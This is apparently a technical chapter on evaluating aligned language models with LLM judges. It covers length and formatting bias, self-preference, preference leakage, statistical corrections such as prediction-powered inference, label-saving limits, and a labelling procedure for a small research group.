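| Win rate against SFT: longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is not robust, because few of the SFT and RLHF answers on that dataset were similar in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the share was 15%. On Stack, the SFT answers were already near the length limit, so RLHF could gain little by lengthening them.

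The length-only reward did as well as the learned one, but the WebGPT results don't fit the explanation that the judges simply preferred long answers. The length-only model averaged 118 tokens there and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Training for length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add description instead. When they removed the penalty, the answers got longer, but the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

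The experiment is therefore weak evidence of length bias in the judges, but good evidence that a win over SFT doesn't show what the reward model has learned. The scores from WebGPT's reward model had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the training pairs by length removed the correlation, but the model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

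### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer a system if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic model to the judge's preferences:

P(judge prefers the system on prompt x) = σ(θ + φ·tanh(d/s) + ψ·γₓ).

The three terms stand for the system, the difference in length, and the prompt:

- θ is the system's overall advantage over the baseline.
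- d is the length of the system's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The function tanh flattens out towards −1 and 1, so extra length matters less when the gap is already large.
- γₓ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly that difficulty affects the comparison.

The difficulties γₓ come from a joint fit to all systems on the leaderboard. The other parameters come from a separate fit for each system, so a new entry doesn't change old scores. The length-controlled win rate then leaves out the length term:

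length-controlled win rate = average over prompts of σ(θ + ψ·γₓ).

Suppose θ is −0.2, φ is 1, and a prompt has γₓ = 0. If the system's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the model predicts that the judge will prefer it with probability σ(−0.2 + 0.76), or 64%. At equal length, the predicted probability is σ(−0.2), or 45%.

The result still behaves like a win rate. A system scores 50% against itself, and swapping the system and the baseline changes a score of 45% to 55%. Dividing a win rate by length would not preserve these properties.

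The regression estimates φ from how the length difference between the system's answers and the baseline's varies across prompts. If the system's answers were always longer by the same amount, the regression could not separate the effect of length from the effect of the system. Because the fitting procedure also penalises large values of φ, it would attribute most of the advantage to the system and correct too little for length.

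That penalty is meant to stop people from cheating by cutting a system's bad answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7%. The length-controlled win rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it, so the penalty reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### What "be concise" and "be verbose" did to the scores

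To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked the same models to be as concise as possible or to "answer with as much detail as possible". The baseline was always GPT-4 Turbo with its standard prompt.

| System | Concise: ordinary / length-controlled | Standard: ordinary / length-controlled | Verbose: ordinary / length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
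| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 23.0 | 18.3 / 23.7 | 24.6 / 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 21.6 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 23.2 / 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 / 15.8 | 9.2 / 19.3 | 12.8 / 22.0 |

One sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 points before the correction and by 10 points after it. The paper's summary figure, the standard deviation across the three prompts relative to the score, fell from about 25% to 10%.

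The improvement was uneven. For the older GPT-4, the range fell only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it rose from 5.4 to 6.2. Both models' relative variation fell mainly because the correction raised their scores. Some of the remaining difference may be legitimate, since a very short answer can leave out something the user needed.

The correction changed the ranking of systems that matter for alignment research. Without it, a version of Mistral trained with DPO, which sampled 16 answers and kept the best, had a win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%, but its answers were almost twice as long. With length control, the DPO model fell to 30.0% and Claude 3 Opus rose to 40.4%. Open models that had been through preference training generally dropped the most places.

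Length control also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 systems, although the gain could be chance (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena's voters may like long answers too, so a closer match with their ranking doesn't show that the bias is gone. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) changed only the length requested from a Llama-3-8B model, and the model's length-controlled win rate still ranged from 23% to 29%.

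### When length is part of the quality

A longer answer may be better because it contains more. If training teaches a model to include a missing step in its instructions, the answer gets longer, and a good judge should prefer it. The regression has no measure of completeness, so it can attribute this improvement to length and remove it. A length-controlled win rate can therefore be too low for a method that makes answers more complete.

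Dubois and colleagues state that the correction assumes the reader wants to compare systems as if their answers were equally long. The ordinary win rate describes the judge's preference between the answers as written. It makes sense to report both, along with average lengths. If a method leads on both, length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it leads only on the ordinary win rate, someone has to read the extra text and decide whether it is useful.

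*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many prompts have no clear expected length and proposes stating a limit in the prompt itself. The systems being compared then have the same limit, and exceeding it is a failure to follow instructions. Evaluators don't have to guess what length users want, but the test measures how systems perform under a limit, which may differ from how they perform in ordinary use.

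Another approach is to change the length and keep the content fixed. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o lengthen one of two answers without adding information, then checked whether the judge changed its verdict. This isolates the effect of padding if the rewriting adds no information.

### Formatting and padding in five judges

Soumik tested five judges with controlled pairs of this kind. The 50 formatting pairs each had the same content in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and in plain prose, and the judges saw each pair in both orders. The 50 length pairs each had a short and a long answer with the same facts, averaging 64 and 178 words. Each bias score is the share of verdicts for the markdown or longer answer minus the share for the other answer, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always picked the markdown or longer answer.

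Soumik compared nine methods, including a plain prompt, swapping the order of the answers, a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning, and panels of several judges. The "combined" method asks for reasoning and rubric scores in both orders and declares a tie if the verdicts differ. Soumik measured agreement with people's labels on MT-Bench, with ties included.

| Judge | Formatting bias, plain prompt | Length bias, plain / combined | Agreement, plain / combined |
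|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 / +0.32 | 66.0% / 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 / +0.36 | 63.5% / 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 / +0.14 | 58.0% / 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 / +0.56 | 65.0% / 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 / +0.28 | 65.0% / 65.7% |

Formatting affected every judge except Llama more than length did, and its effect was strong in four of the five judges. The effect was strongest for mathematics and factual questions, where Claude always chose markdown, and weakest for creative writing, where Claude had no preference and GPT-4o favoured prose. Arena-Hard's prompts are mostly technical, so they are more exposed to this bias than story prompts would be.

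The length results are less certain. With 50 pairs, the margin of error can be as large as 0.28, so Claude's apparent preference for short answers may be chance. The gap between Claude and Llama is too large to be chance, so the judges do seem to differ. One of the paper's summary statements is that all five judges preferred concise answers, but its results table contradicts this. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the rewrite that should have been longer came out shorter, and Soumik counted whichever answer was actually longer as the long one.

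Another 25 pairs each contained a complete answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. With the plain prompt, the judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. They could detect missing content, though some also rewarded padding.

### Whether people share the preference for markdown

A judge's preference for markdown is a bias only if readers don't share it. Soumik and one volunteer each chose between the two versions in 30 of the formatting pairs, without knowing the judges' verdicts. They picked markdown 57% of the time. Among the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83% and Llama 73%. GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the two people. Llama called most of its remaining pairs a tie and chose prose only 3% of the time, so when it did choose a version, it almost always chose markdown.

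The human figure of 57% comes from only two annotators, one of them the paper's author, and has a margin of error of about 13 points. Even at the top of that range, it would be well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%. The annotators agreed on only 53% of pairs, which suggests that the choice is mostly a matter of taste when the content is the same. Readers with a technical problem might still find markdown more useful.

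### Higher agreement without less bias

The combined method raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama, but hardly changed it for the other two. After correction for the number of comparisons, the gains for Claude and Flash remain statistically significant, but the gain for Llama does not. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points, which remains significant after correction under one of the paper's two tests.

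Length bias rose for four of the five judges, so these gains didn't come from removing it. Formatting bias barely changed under the combined method, from 0.68 to 0.73 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Step-by-step reasoning lowered formatting bias to 0.49 and 0.60, respectively, which is still a strong preference.

Ties may explain part of Flash's improvement. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, but Flash did so for only 4% with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined method. A judge that declares more ties has more chances to match people's ties. This would raise its agreement with people without making it fairer to a system that writes short, plain answers.

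The best method also depended on the test. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%. The combined method lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5% on the same test. Anyone using one of these methods to counter a bias should therefore measure that bias directly. For formatting, Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging.

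### Why an audit of 21 judges found almost no length effect

Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. Across MT-Bench pairs judged in both orders, the correlation was below 0.011 for every judge. It was 0.001 for Llama 3.3 70B, which had the strongest length preference in Soumik's study.

In ordinary MT-Bench pairs, the answers differ in content as well as length, so a judge biased toward longer answers could still show no correlation between length and preference if the shorter answers happened to be better. A fair judge could show a positive correlation if the longer answers were more complete. A preference that matters only when two answers are otherwise equal would also be hard to see among many pairs with a clear winner. Controlled pairs can detect such a preference, but they don't show how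 often it decides a real comparison. Like position bias, it probably matters most when the systems being compared are similar.

The audit's correlations are also closer to zero than chance alone would typically produce. If verdicts had nothing to do with length, a correlation over 2,391 pairs would still typically be 0.01 or 0.02 away from zero, but all but three judges had correlations within 0.005 of zero. A mistake in combining the two orders could produce this. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the length difference. If the program recorded each verdict by answer instead of by position, the verdict would keep its sign, and the two orders would cancel out for any consistent judge. The paper's definition doesn't rule out this mistake.

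The result is therefore weak evidence that length bias has disappeared. Norman and colleagues also warn against applying it to other judging prompts. A more informative test would use ordinary pairs and compare how often the judge chooses the longer answer with how often people do.

### Self-preference and answers that really are better

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own or its model family's outputs more than their quality merits. It is hard to measure because the judge's choices also depend on real differences in quality. If δ is the real difference in quality and b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, the judge picks that answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is the logistic function. A judge that picks its own answers 73% of the time may have written better ones (δ = 1, b = 0) or may be biased (δ = 0, b = 1).

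Separating self-preference from a real difference in quality requires an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority verdict of three other models, and subtracted the win rate under that verdict from the win rate the judge gave itself. In one comparison with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B's answers had a win rate of 54.5% under the independent verdict, 52.3% with Qwen as judge and 50.0% with Llama as judge. On that evidence, Llama overrated its own answers and Qwen did not, although the two judges' figures alone would suggest mild self-preference by Qwen.

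The independent verdicts agreed with people on 74% of 100 test pairs, so they are a rough standard. A bigger problem is that a weak judge can score high on this measure by judging at random. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version, and Chen and colleagues concluded that large models have less self-preference. But if a tiny model's answers deserved to win 8% of the time against a much stronger opponent, and it judged by coin toss, it would give itself 50% and score 42 points without favouring itself.

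### A control for poor judgement

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control to test whether judges choose their own bad answers because they wrote them. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a reference answer, and recorded the probability that the judge chose its own. Then they replaced that answer with another model's answer to the same question that was also wrong or worse than the reference. If the judge chose the other model's answer just as often, its mistakes were not due to its having written the answer.

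They applied the control to 37,448 evaluation pairs and four earlier experimental designs. These included the one in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), which used mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions so that a program could check the answers. On average, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

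The average hides a pattern that reverses the earlier conclusion about size. These are the results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval's prompts:

| Judge size (parameters) | Chose its own worse answer | Difference from choosing another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
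| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest models judged at close to chance, whichever model had written the answer. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but a greater share of those mistakes favoured their own answers. The last column covers only prompts where the judge's own answer was worse, so the effect on the overall win rate is smaller than the figures in that column. If those prompts were 40% of the total, an effect of 11.9 points would add about 5 points to the win rate.

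The control isn't perfect, since two answers can both be worse than the reference without being equally bad. Restricting the comparison to identical wrong answers, or to models of comparable ability, gave similar results with more noise. On AlpacaEval, the quality labels also came from language models. Earlier research had recommended asking judges to reason before judging as a way to reduce self-preference. This helped in some cases but increased the bias in others, especially for Qwen models.

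Not every judge favours its own answers. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged one another's answers to Arena-Hard's prompts. Their ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below the other judges' average, for GPT-4o, to 90% above it, for GLM-4-Flash. That average only approximates true quality, because judges can share a bias.

For ranking systems, self-preference may matter less than these figures suggest. When Dubois and colleagues changed AlpacaEval's judge from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude 3 Opus, Claude's win rate rose from 40.4% to 43.3%. With Mistral Large as the judge, it was 47.5%. The order of the five systems they compared didn't change, but two versions of an alignment method are usually much closer together than those systems were.

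### Recognition, labels and familiar text

One explanation for self-preference is that models recognise their own writing. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more. Roytburg and colleagues reran the preference part of those experiments with their control. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, GPT-4 was less likely to choose the worse summary if it had written it (49% of the time) than if another model had (about 67%). The sample was only 59 articles, and GPT-5 supplied the quality labels, but the results for a second news dataset and for GPT-3.5 were in the same direction.

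Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated actual authorship from the judge's belief about it. They used a task without correct answers, in which models made selections instead of writing text, so style couldn't reveal the author. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. Judges gave a selection higher scores when it was labelled as their own and lower scores when it was labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. This supports the usual practice of hiding system names from the judge, although an answer that names its own developer could still reveal its source.

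A judge's written explanation does not reliably reveal such effects. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached invented labels to answers and swapped them. On factual questions, labelling one answer 2025 and the other 1950 shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the newer label, but none of its explanations mentioned the date.

A judge could favour its own answers because the text is familiar, even if it doesn't recognise them as its own and no label identifies them. A model usually generates text to which it assigns high probability, so its own answers have low perplexity when it judges them. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, cite earlier evidence that judges overrate low-perplexity text. They had 12 models caption images and score one another's captions, then adjusted for how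 strict each judge was and how good each model's captions were. All 12 judges favoured their own captions, and some also favoured captions from models in the same family. Related models assign high probability to similar text, so the preference for the same family fits the familiarity explanation, although the study didn't manipulate perplexity to test it.

Two experiments by Chen and colleagues also fit the explanation that judges prefer familiar text. When another model rewrote both answers in the same style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Training two different models on the same data also reduced both models' scores. Either change could make the two answers equally familiar to the judge. It could also make them closer in quality, which would lower a weak judge's score even if the judge did not favor its own answers.

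If judges do favour familiar text, a method that preserves unusual answers would win fewer comparisons because the judge assigns those answers low probability. The results would then appear to show a trade-off between diversity and quality, even if people liked both kinds of answer equally.

### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a system trained on its outputs. Many teams build SFT data from a strong model's answers, and the same model or a close relative is often a convenient judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges clearly favoured "student" models trained on data the judge had generated, a bias it calls preference leakage. The bias was stronger for smaller students and for some types of question. It was also hard to detect, especially on subjective questions, where there is no correct answer to check the judge's verdict against.

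A team that compares SFT on a strong model's answers with SFT on human answers, and uses that strong model as the judge, gives the first method an advantage. Hiding system names doesn't remove the advantage, because the model trained on the strong model's answers has learned the judge's phrasing and layout.

A team can detect judges' bias toward their own students by using two judges that each have a student in the comparison. Suppose the team trains two copies of one base model, one on answers from model P and one on answers from model Q, then uses P and Q as judges. P prefers its own student on 58% of prompts, and Q prefers its own on 56%, which leaves P's student with 44%. Both judges saw the same answers, so quality can't explain the 14-point disagreement. If the two biases are equally large, P's student would win about 51% without them.

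The simpler precaution is to use a judge from a model family that supplied none of the training data. This can be difficult because public training sets often mix answers from several models. The judge and the model that wrote the data may also have learned from some of the same sources, even if they come from different companies.

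## Correcting a win rate for the judge's errors

Using a judge from an unrelated model family removes one source of bias, but any judge that makes more mistakes against one system than the other can still produce a false ranking. Suppose systems A and B are equally good, so that over 1,000 prompts people prefer A's answer on 500 and B's on 500. The judge picks A on 80% of the prompts where people prefer A, but it picks B on only 60% of those where people prefer B:

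| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer A (500 prompts) | 400 | 100 |
| People prefer B (500 prompts) | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 600 | 400 |

The judge agrees with people on 70% of prompts and gives A a win rate of 60%. A has no real lead, but the usual 95% interval of 57% to 63% makes its lead look well established.

### The two-rate correction

The judge's sensitivity is the share of A's true wins that it gives to A, here 0.8. Its specificity is the share of B's true wins that it gives to B, here 0.6. If h is the share of prompts on which people prefer A, the judge reports

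p = h·sensitivity + (1 − h)·(1 − specificity).

Solving for h gives the correction:

h = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the formula gives (0.6 + 0.6 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.2/0.4, or 50%, which is the true win rate. Epidemiologists have used the same formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Someone who knows only that the judge agrees with people 70% of the time might use 0.7 for both rates in the formula. The result is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.4, or 75%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 60%. The 75% would be correct if the judge erred equally often against both systems, but this judge errs twice as often against B, perhaps because A's answers are longer or closer to the judge's own style.

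The rates therefore have to be measured on the two systems being compared, not taken from a judge's published agreement on MT-Bench or from an earlier pair of models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how wrong a correction can be when the rates don't fit the systems. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions as right or wrong, so the true accuracies were known. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with a single set of rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49.

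That error is large because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. This denominator was only 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the rates. On mathematics questions, the judge's denominators for the two models did not differ significantly, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was really 0.3 points ahead. When two systems are close, finding no clear difference in the judge's rates is therefore only weak evidence that a shared correction will rank them correctly.

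### Where the rates come from

People have to label some of the comparisons. They choose between A's and B's answers on a sample of prompts, and the judge's verdicts on those prompts give the two rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how the uncertainty in these rates affects the corrected win rate. If the judge compares the systems on n prompts, and the labelled sample has m_A prompts on which people prefer A and m_B on which they prefer B, the variance is approximately

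[ p(1 − p)/n + h²·sens(1 − sens)/m_A + (1 − h)²·spec(1 − spec)/m_B ] / (sens + spec − 1)².

The first term shrinks as the judge compares more prompts, but the other two shrink only as people add more labels. With 2,000 judged prompts and 100 labels of each kind, the judge from the example gives a corrected win rate of 50% with a margin of 16.4 points. Unlimited judge verdicts would reduce the margin only to 15.5 points.

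That interval is much wider than the one around the raw 60%, but it contains the true win rate. In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, Lee and colleagues' intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except near the few values at which the judge's two kinds of error cancel out.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that a judge's bias can't be estimated from its verdicts alone when each answer has its own unknown quality. In that case, adding a term for answer length to a Bradley–Terry model can't replace the labels. Suppose a long answer beats a short one as often as a score difference of 1 would predict. The long answer may be better by 1, or the two may be equally good and the judge may have a length bias worth 1. The verdicts would be the same in either case.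 In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, every split between quality and bias fitted equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

The corrected score then depends on an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated. In one set of simulations, the correction helped when this was roughly true and did harm once the correlation between the two passed a point between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate makes a similar assumption. If a system's longer answers tend to win more often, it attributes that tendency to their length. Human labels, or showing the judge the same content at two lengths, can separate the judge's preference for length from real differences in quality.

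### Prediction-powered inference

In the example, people labelled 200 prompts. Their choices alone give a win rate with a margin of error of 6.9 points, less than half that of the two-rate correction. The correction is less precise because it uses the labels only to estimate how often the judge errs, not to count how often each system won on those prompts.

Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of information. It starts with the judge's win rate on a large set of prompts and adds the average difference between people and the judge on a small labelled set:

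estimate = (judge's win rate on N unlabelled prompts) + (people's win rate − judge's win rate on n labelled prompts).

Suppose the judge picks A on 60% of 2,000 unlabelled prompts. On 200 labelled prompts, people prefer A on 104 (52%) and the judge picks A on 124 (62%). The judge overrates A by 10 points on the labelled set, so the corrected estimate of A's win rate is 60 − 10 = 50%. The judge picked A slightly more often on the labelled prompts than on the unlabelled ones, which suggests that the labelled prompts happened to favour A. Using the larger set corrects for this.

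This estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, provided the labelled prompts are a random sample of the same kind as the rest. Its variance is approximately

(variance of the judge's score)/N + (variance of the difference between judge and people)/n.

If the judge and people disagree often, the second term is large. Here they disagree on 60 of the 200 prompts, and the margin is 7.8 points, slightly wider than it would be without the judge.

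A refined version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = people's win rate + λ·(judge's win rate on unlabelled prompts − judge's win rate on labelled prompts).

The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. In the example it is about 0.38, so the estimate is 52 + 0.38 × (60 − 62), or 51.2%, with a margin of 6.4 points. The 2,000 judge verdicts improve the precision as much as 35 extra human labels would. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to people's, the best λ would be zero and the estimate would use only the human labels.

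In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. The judge was so poor that the estimate depended almost entirely on the labelled questions, which may have happened to favour Gemma.

The two methods also make different assumptions. Lee and colleagues point out that the two-rate correction remains valid if A wins more often on the labelled prompts than on the others, as long as the judge's two rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that case. A team that can draw its labelled prompts at random doesn't need this advantage. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a third method, a maximum-likelihood fit that includes the judge's error rates and can let those rates vary between groups of outputs.

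### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much any such method can help. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, no unbiased estimator can get more precision from n human labels than n/(1 − ρ²) human labels would give on their own. They also prove that prediction-powered inference with the best λ reaches this limit. In the running example ρ² is about 0.17, so adding judge verdicts to 200 human labels could give at most the precision of about 240 human labels.

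Their main theorem applies when the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are. In that case, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

The proof checks all possible combinations of error rates, but the decisive case is easy to follow. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge's verdict is right on 900 of the 1,000 answers. The judge is most useful if it catches all 100 wrong answers, so that every answer it passes is right. Its 100 mistakes must then be correct answers that it rejects. It therefore rejects 200 answers, half of them wrong, and only a person can tell which half. When failures are rare, this leaves about half of the original uncertainty, so about half of the labels are still necessary. In this example, ρ² is 0.44 and each label counts as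 1.8 labels.

The result assumes scores of 0 or 1, labels on a random sample, and an estimator that ignores the content of the prompts. Dorner and colleagues show that a similar limit holds for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities. A judge that makes only a fraction ε of the model's mistakes could reduce the number of labels needed by more, up to a factor of 2/ε. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong judge evaluates a weak model. In their tests on multiple-choice questions, reductions above a factor of two with ordinary verdicts appeared only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 as the judge did not reach a factor of two for any of the six models.

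The theorem's condition rarely applies to two versions of an alignment method. In a comparison, the model's score is its win rate, which will be near 50%, and most judges agree with people more often than that. The general limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) still applies. If the systems are evenly matched and the judge errs equally often against both, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1:

| Judge's agreement with people | Most that one human label can be worth |
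|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 labels |
| 80% | 1.6 labels |
| 85% | 2.0 labels |
| 90% | 2.8 labels |

Two experts agreed on only 81% of MT-Bench pairs, even with ties excluded, so judges will seldom do much better than a factor of two on open-ended prompts. The two-rate correction has a similar threshold. For evenly matched systems and equal error rates, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that the correction beats simple human evaluation only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval.

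### Whether a judge may replace a person

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for teams that want to know whether they can stop collecting labels for a task. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out each annotator in turn and compares how well the judge's label and that annotator's label match the remaining annotators' labels on every item. It then calculates the percentage of items on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and the percentage on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats the annotator if its percentage is significantly higher than the annotator's percentage minus ε, an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1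 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for running several tests.

Suppose that, out of 100 items, the judge matches the other annotators better on 15, the annotator matches them better on 20, and the two tie on 65. The judge does at least as well as the annotator on 80% of items, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 85%. With an allowance of ε = 0.2, the judge clearly beats this annotator (p = 0.007), but with ε = 0.1 it doesn't (p = 0.2). So the result can depend on the choice of ε.

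None of the six models in the original study passed the test on the full MT-Bench data, although GPT-4 had agreed with the experts there more often than the experts agreed with each other. One reason may be that the data had only about two labels per item, so the test often compared the judge and the left-out expert with just one other person. Failing this test doesn't prove that a judge is worse than a person.

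Calderon and colleagues' test also requires the same people to label every item, which is unusual in preference data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and measures how well the three labels agree before and after the swap. The model passes if it is statistically clear that the swap increases disagreement by no more than 10%. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

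In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, 35% of the pairings passed with a step-by-step prompt. The figure rose to 47% when Omar and colleagues counted the best of up to five prompting methods for each pairing, although more attempts also give a model more chances to pass by luck. Results varied between tasks and models. On MultiPref, a set of human preferences between model answers, agreement among people was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.33 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one person and fell to 0.24 when GPT-5.6 Terra did. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement among people is below 0.2, because even random labels can pass when agreement is very low.

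Passing either test doesn't guarantee an unbiased win rate. Both tests apply to the labels as a whole and allow some extra errors. If most of those errors favour the same system, they can determine which system wins a close comparison.

### Panels of judges

Another common remedy is to take a majority vote among several judges. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time with three judges, 84% with five, and 96% with 17.

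Real panels fall well short of this. The 17-model panel of Ba and colleagues contradicted users on 34% of Chatbot Arena items and was wrong on 23% of items from MMLU, a test of general knowledge with known answers. Panels of five or six judges on three other benchmarks had error rates between 19% and 37%.

Judges often make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues used the correlation between a single model's repeated votes to predict the accuracy of the majority. On LLMBar, their predictions were typically off by 8 percentage points when they treated the votes as independent, and including the correlation reduced the error to less than 1 point. For a judge with 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.7, roughly what they found for the MiniMax models, the formula that includes the correlation predicts a majority accuracy of 70.4% with three votes and 70.6% with five.

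Combining judges more cleverly doesn't remove errors they share. In *UDA*, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to pull each judge's ratings towards the average of ten judges. On 100 prompts with human labels, the judges' average correlation with people rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But they acknowledge that the method may reinforce a bias that most judges share. Four of the five judges in Soumik's study strongly preferred markdown, so their consensus would favour it too.

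Panels are more useful for finding doubtful verdicts. Ba and colleagues compute a risk score for each item without human labels. The score rises when the panel is nearly split, when a judge's confidence doesn't fit the other judges' verdicts, and when verdicts change with the order of the answers or the wording of the instructions. On MMLU, the error rate was 6% in the lower-risk half of the items, compared with 23% overall. On Chatbot Arena, panels still contradicted users on about 20% of the items in the lower-risk half.

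A team could have people label the riskiest items, but it shouldn't treat those labels as a random sample when correcting the win rate. The judge makes more mistakes on these items, so the correction would be wrong for the rest.

### A procedure for a small research group

Suppose a group wants to know whether SFT followed by DPO gives better answers than SFT alone. It has 1,000 prompts, one judge, and about 17 hours of annotators' time, enough for 500 human comparisons at two minutes each.

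1. Before seeing any results, the group fixes the prompts, the judge, its template and the treatment of ties. The judge then compares the two systems on all 1,000 prompts in both orders, and the group averages the two verdicts.
2. The group draws 300 of the prompts at random for human labelling. Three people each label the same 100, and one person labels each of the other 200. They see the answers in random order, without system names or the judge's verdicts.
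3. Each labelled prompt gets a human score, which is the share of its annotators who preferred the DPO answer, with a tie counted as half. Prediction-powered inference can use these fractions directly, whereas the two-rate formula needs a clear winner on every prompt.
4. The group computes the PPI++ estimate from the 300 labelled and 700 unlabelled prompts. It gets the interval by resampling prompts within each set, always keeping a prompt's human and judge scores together.
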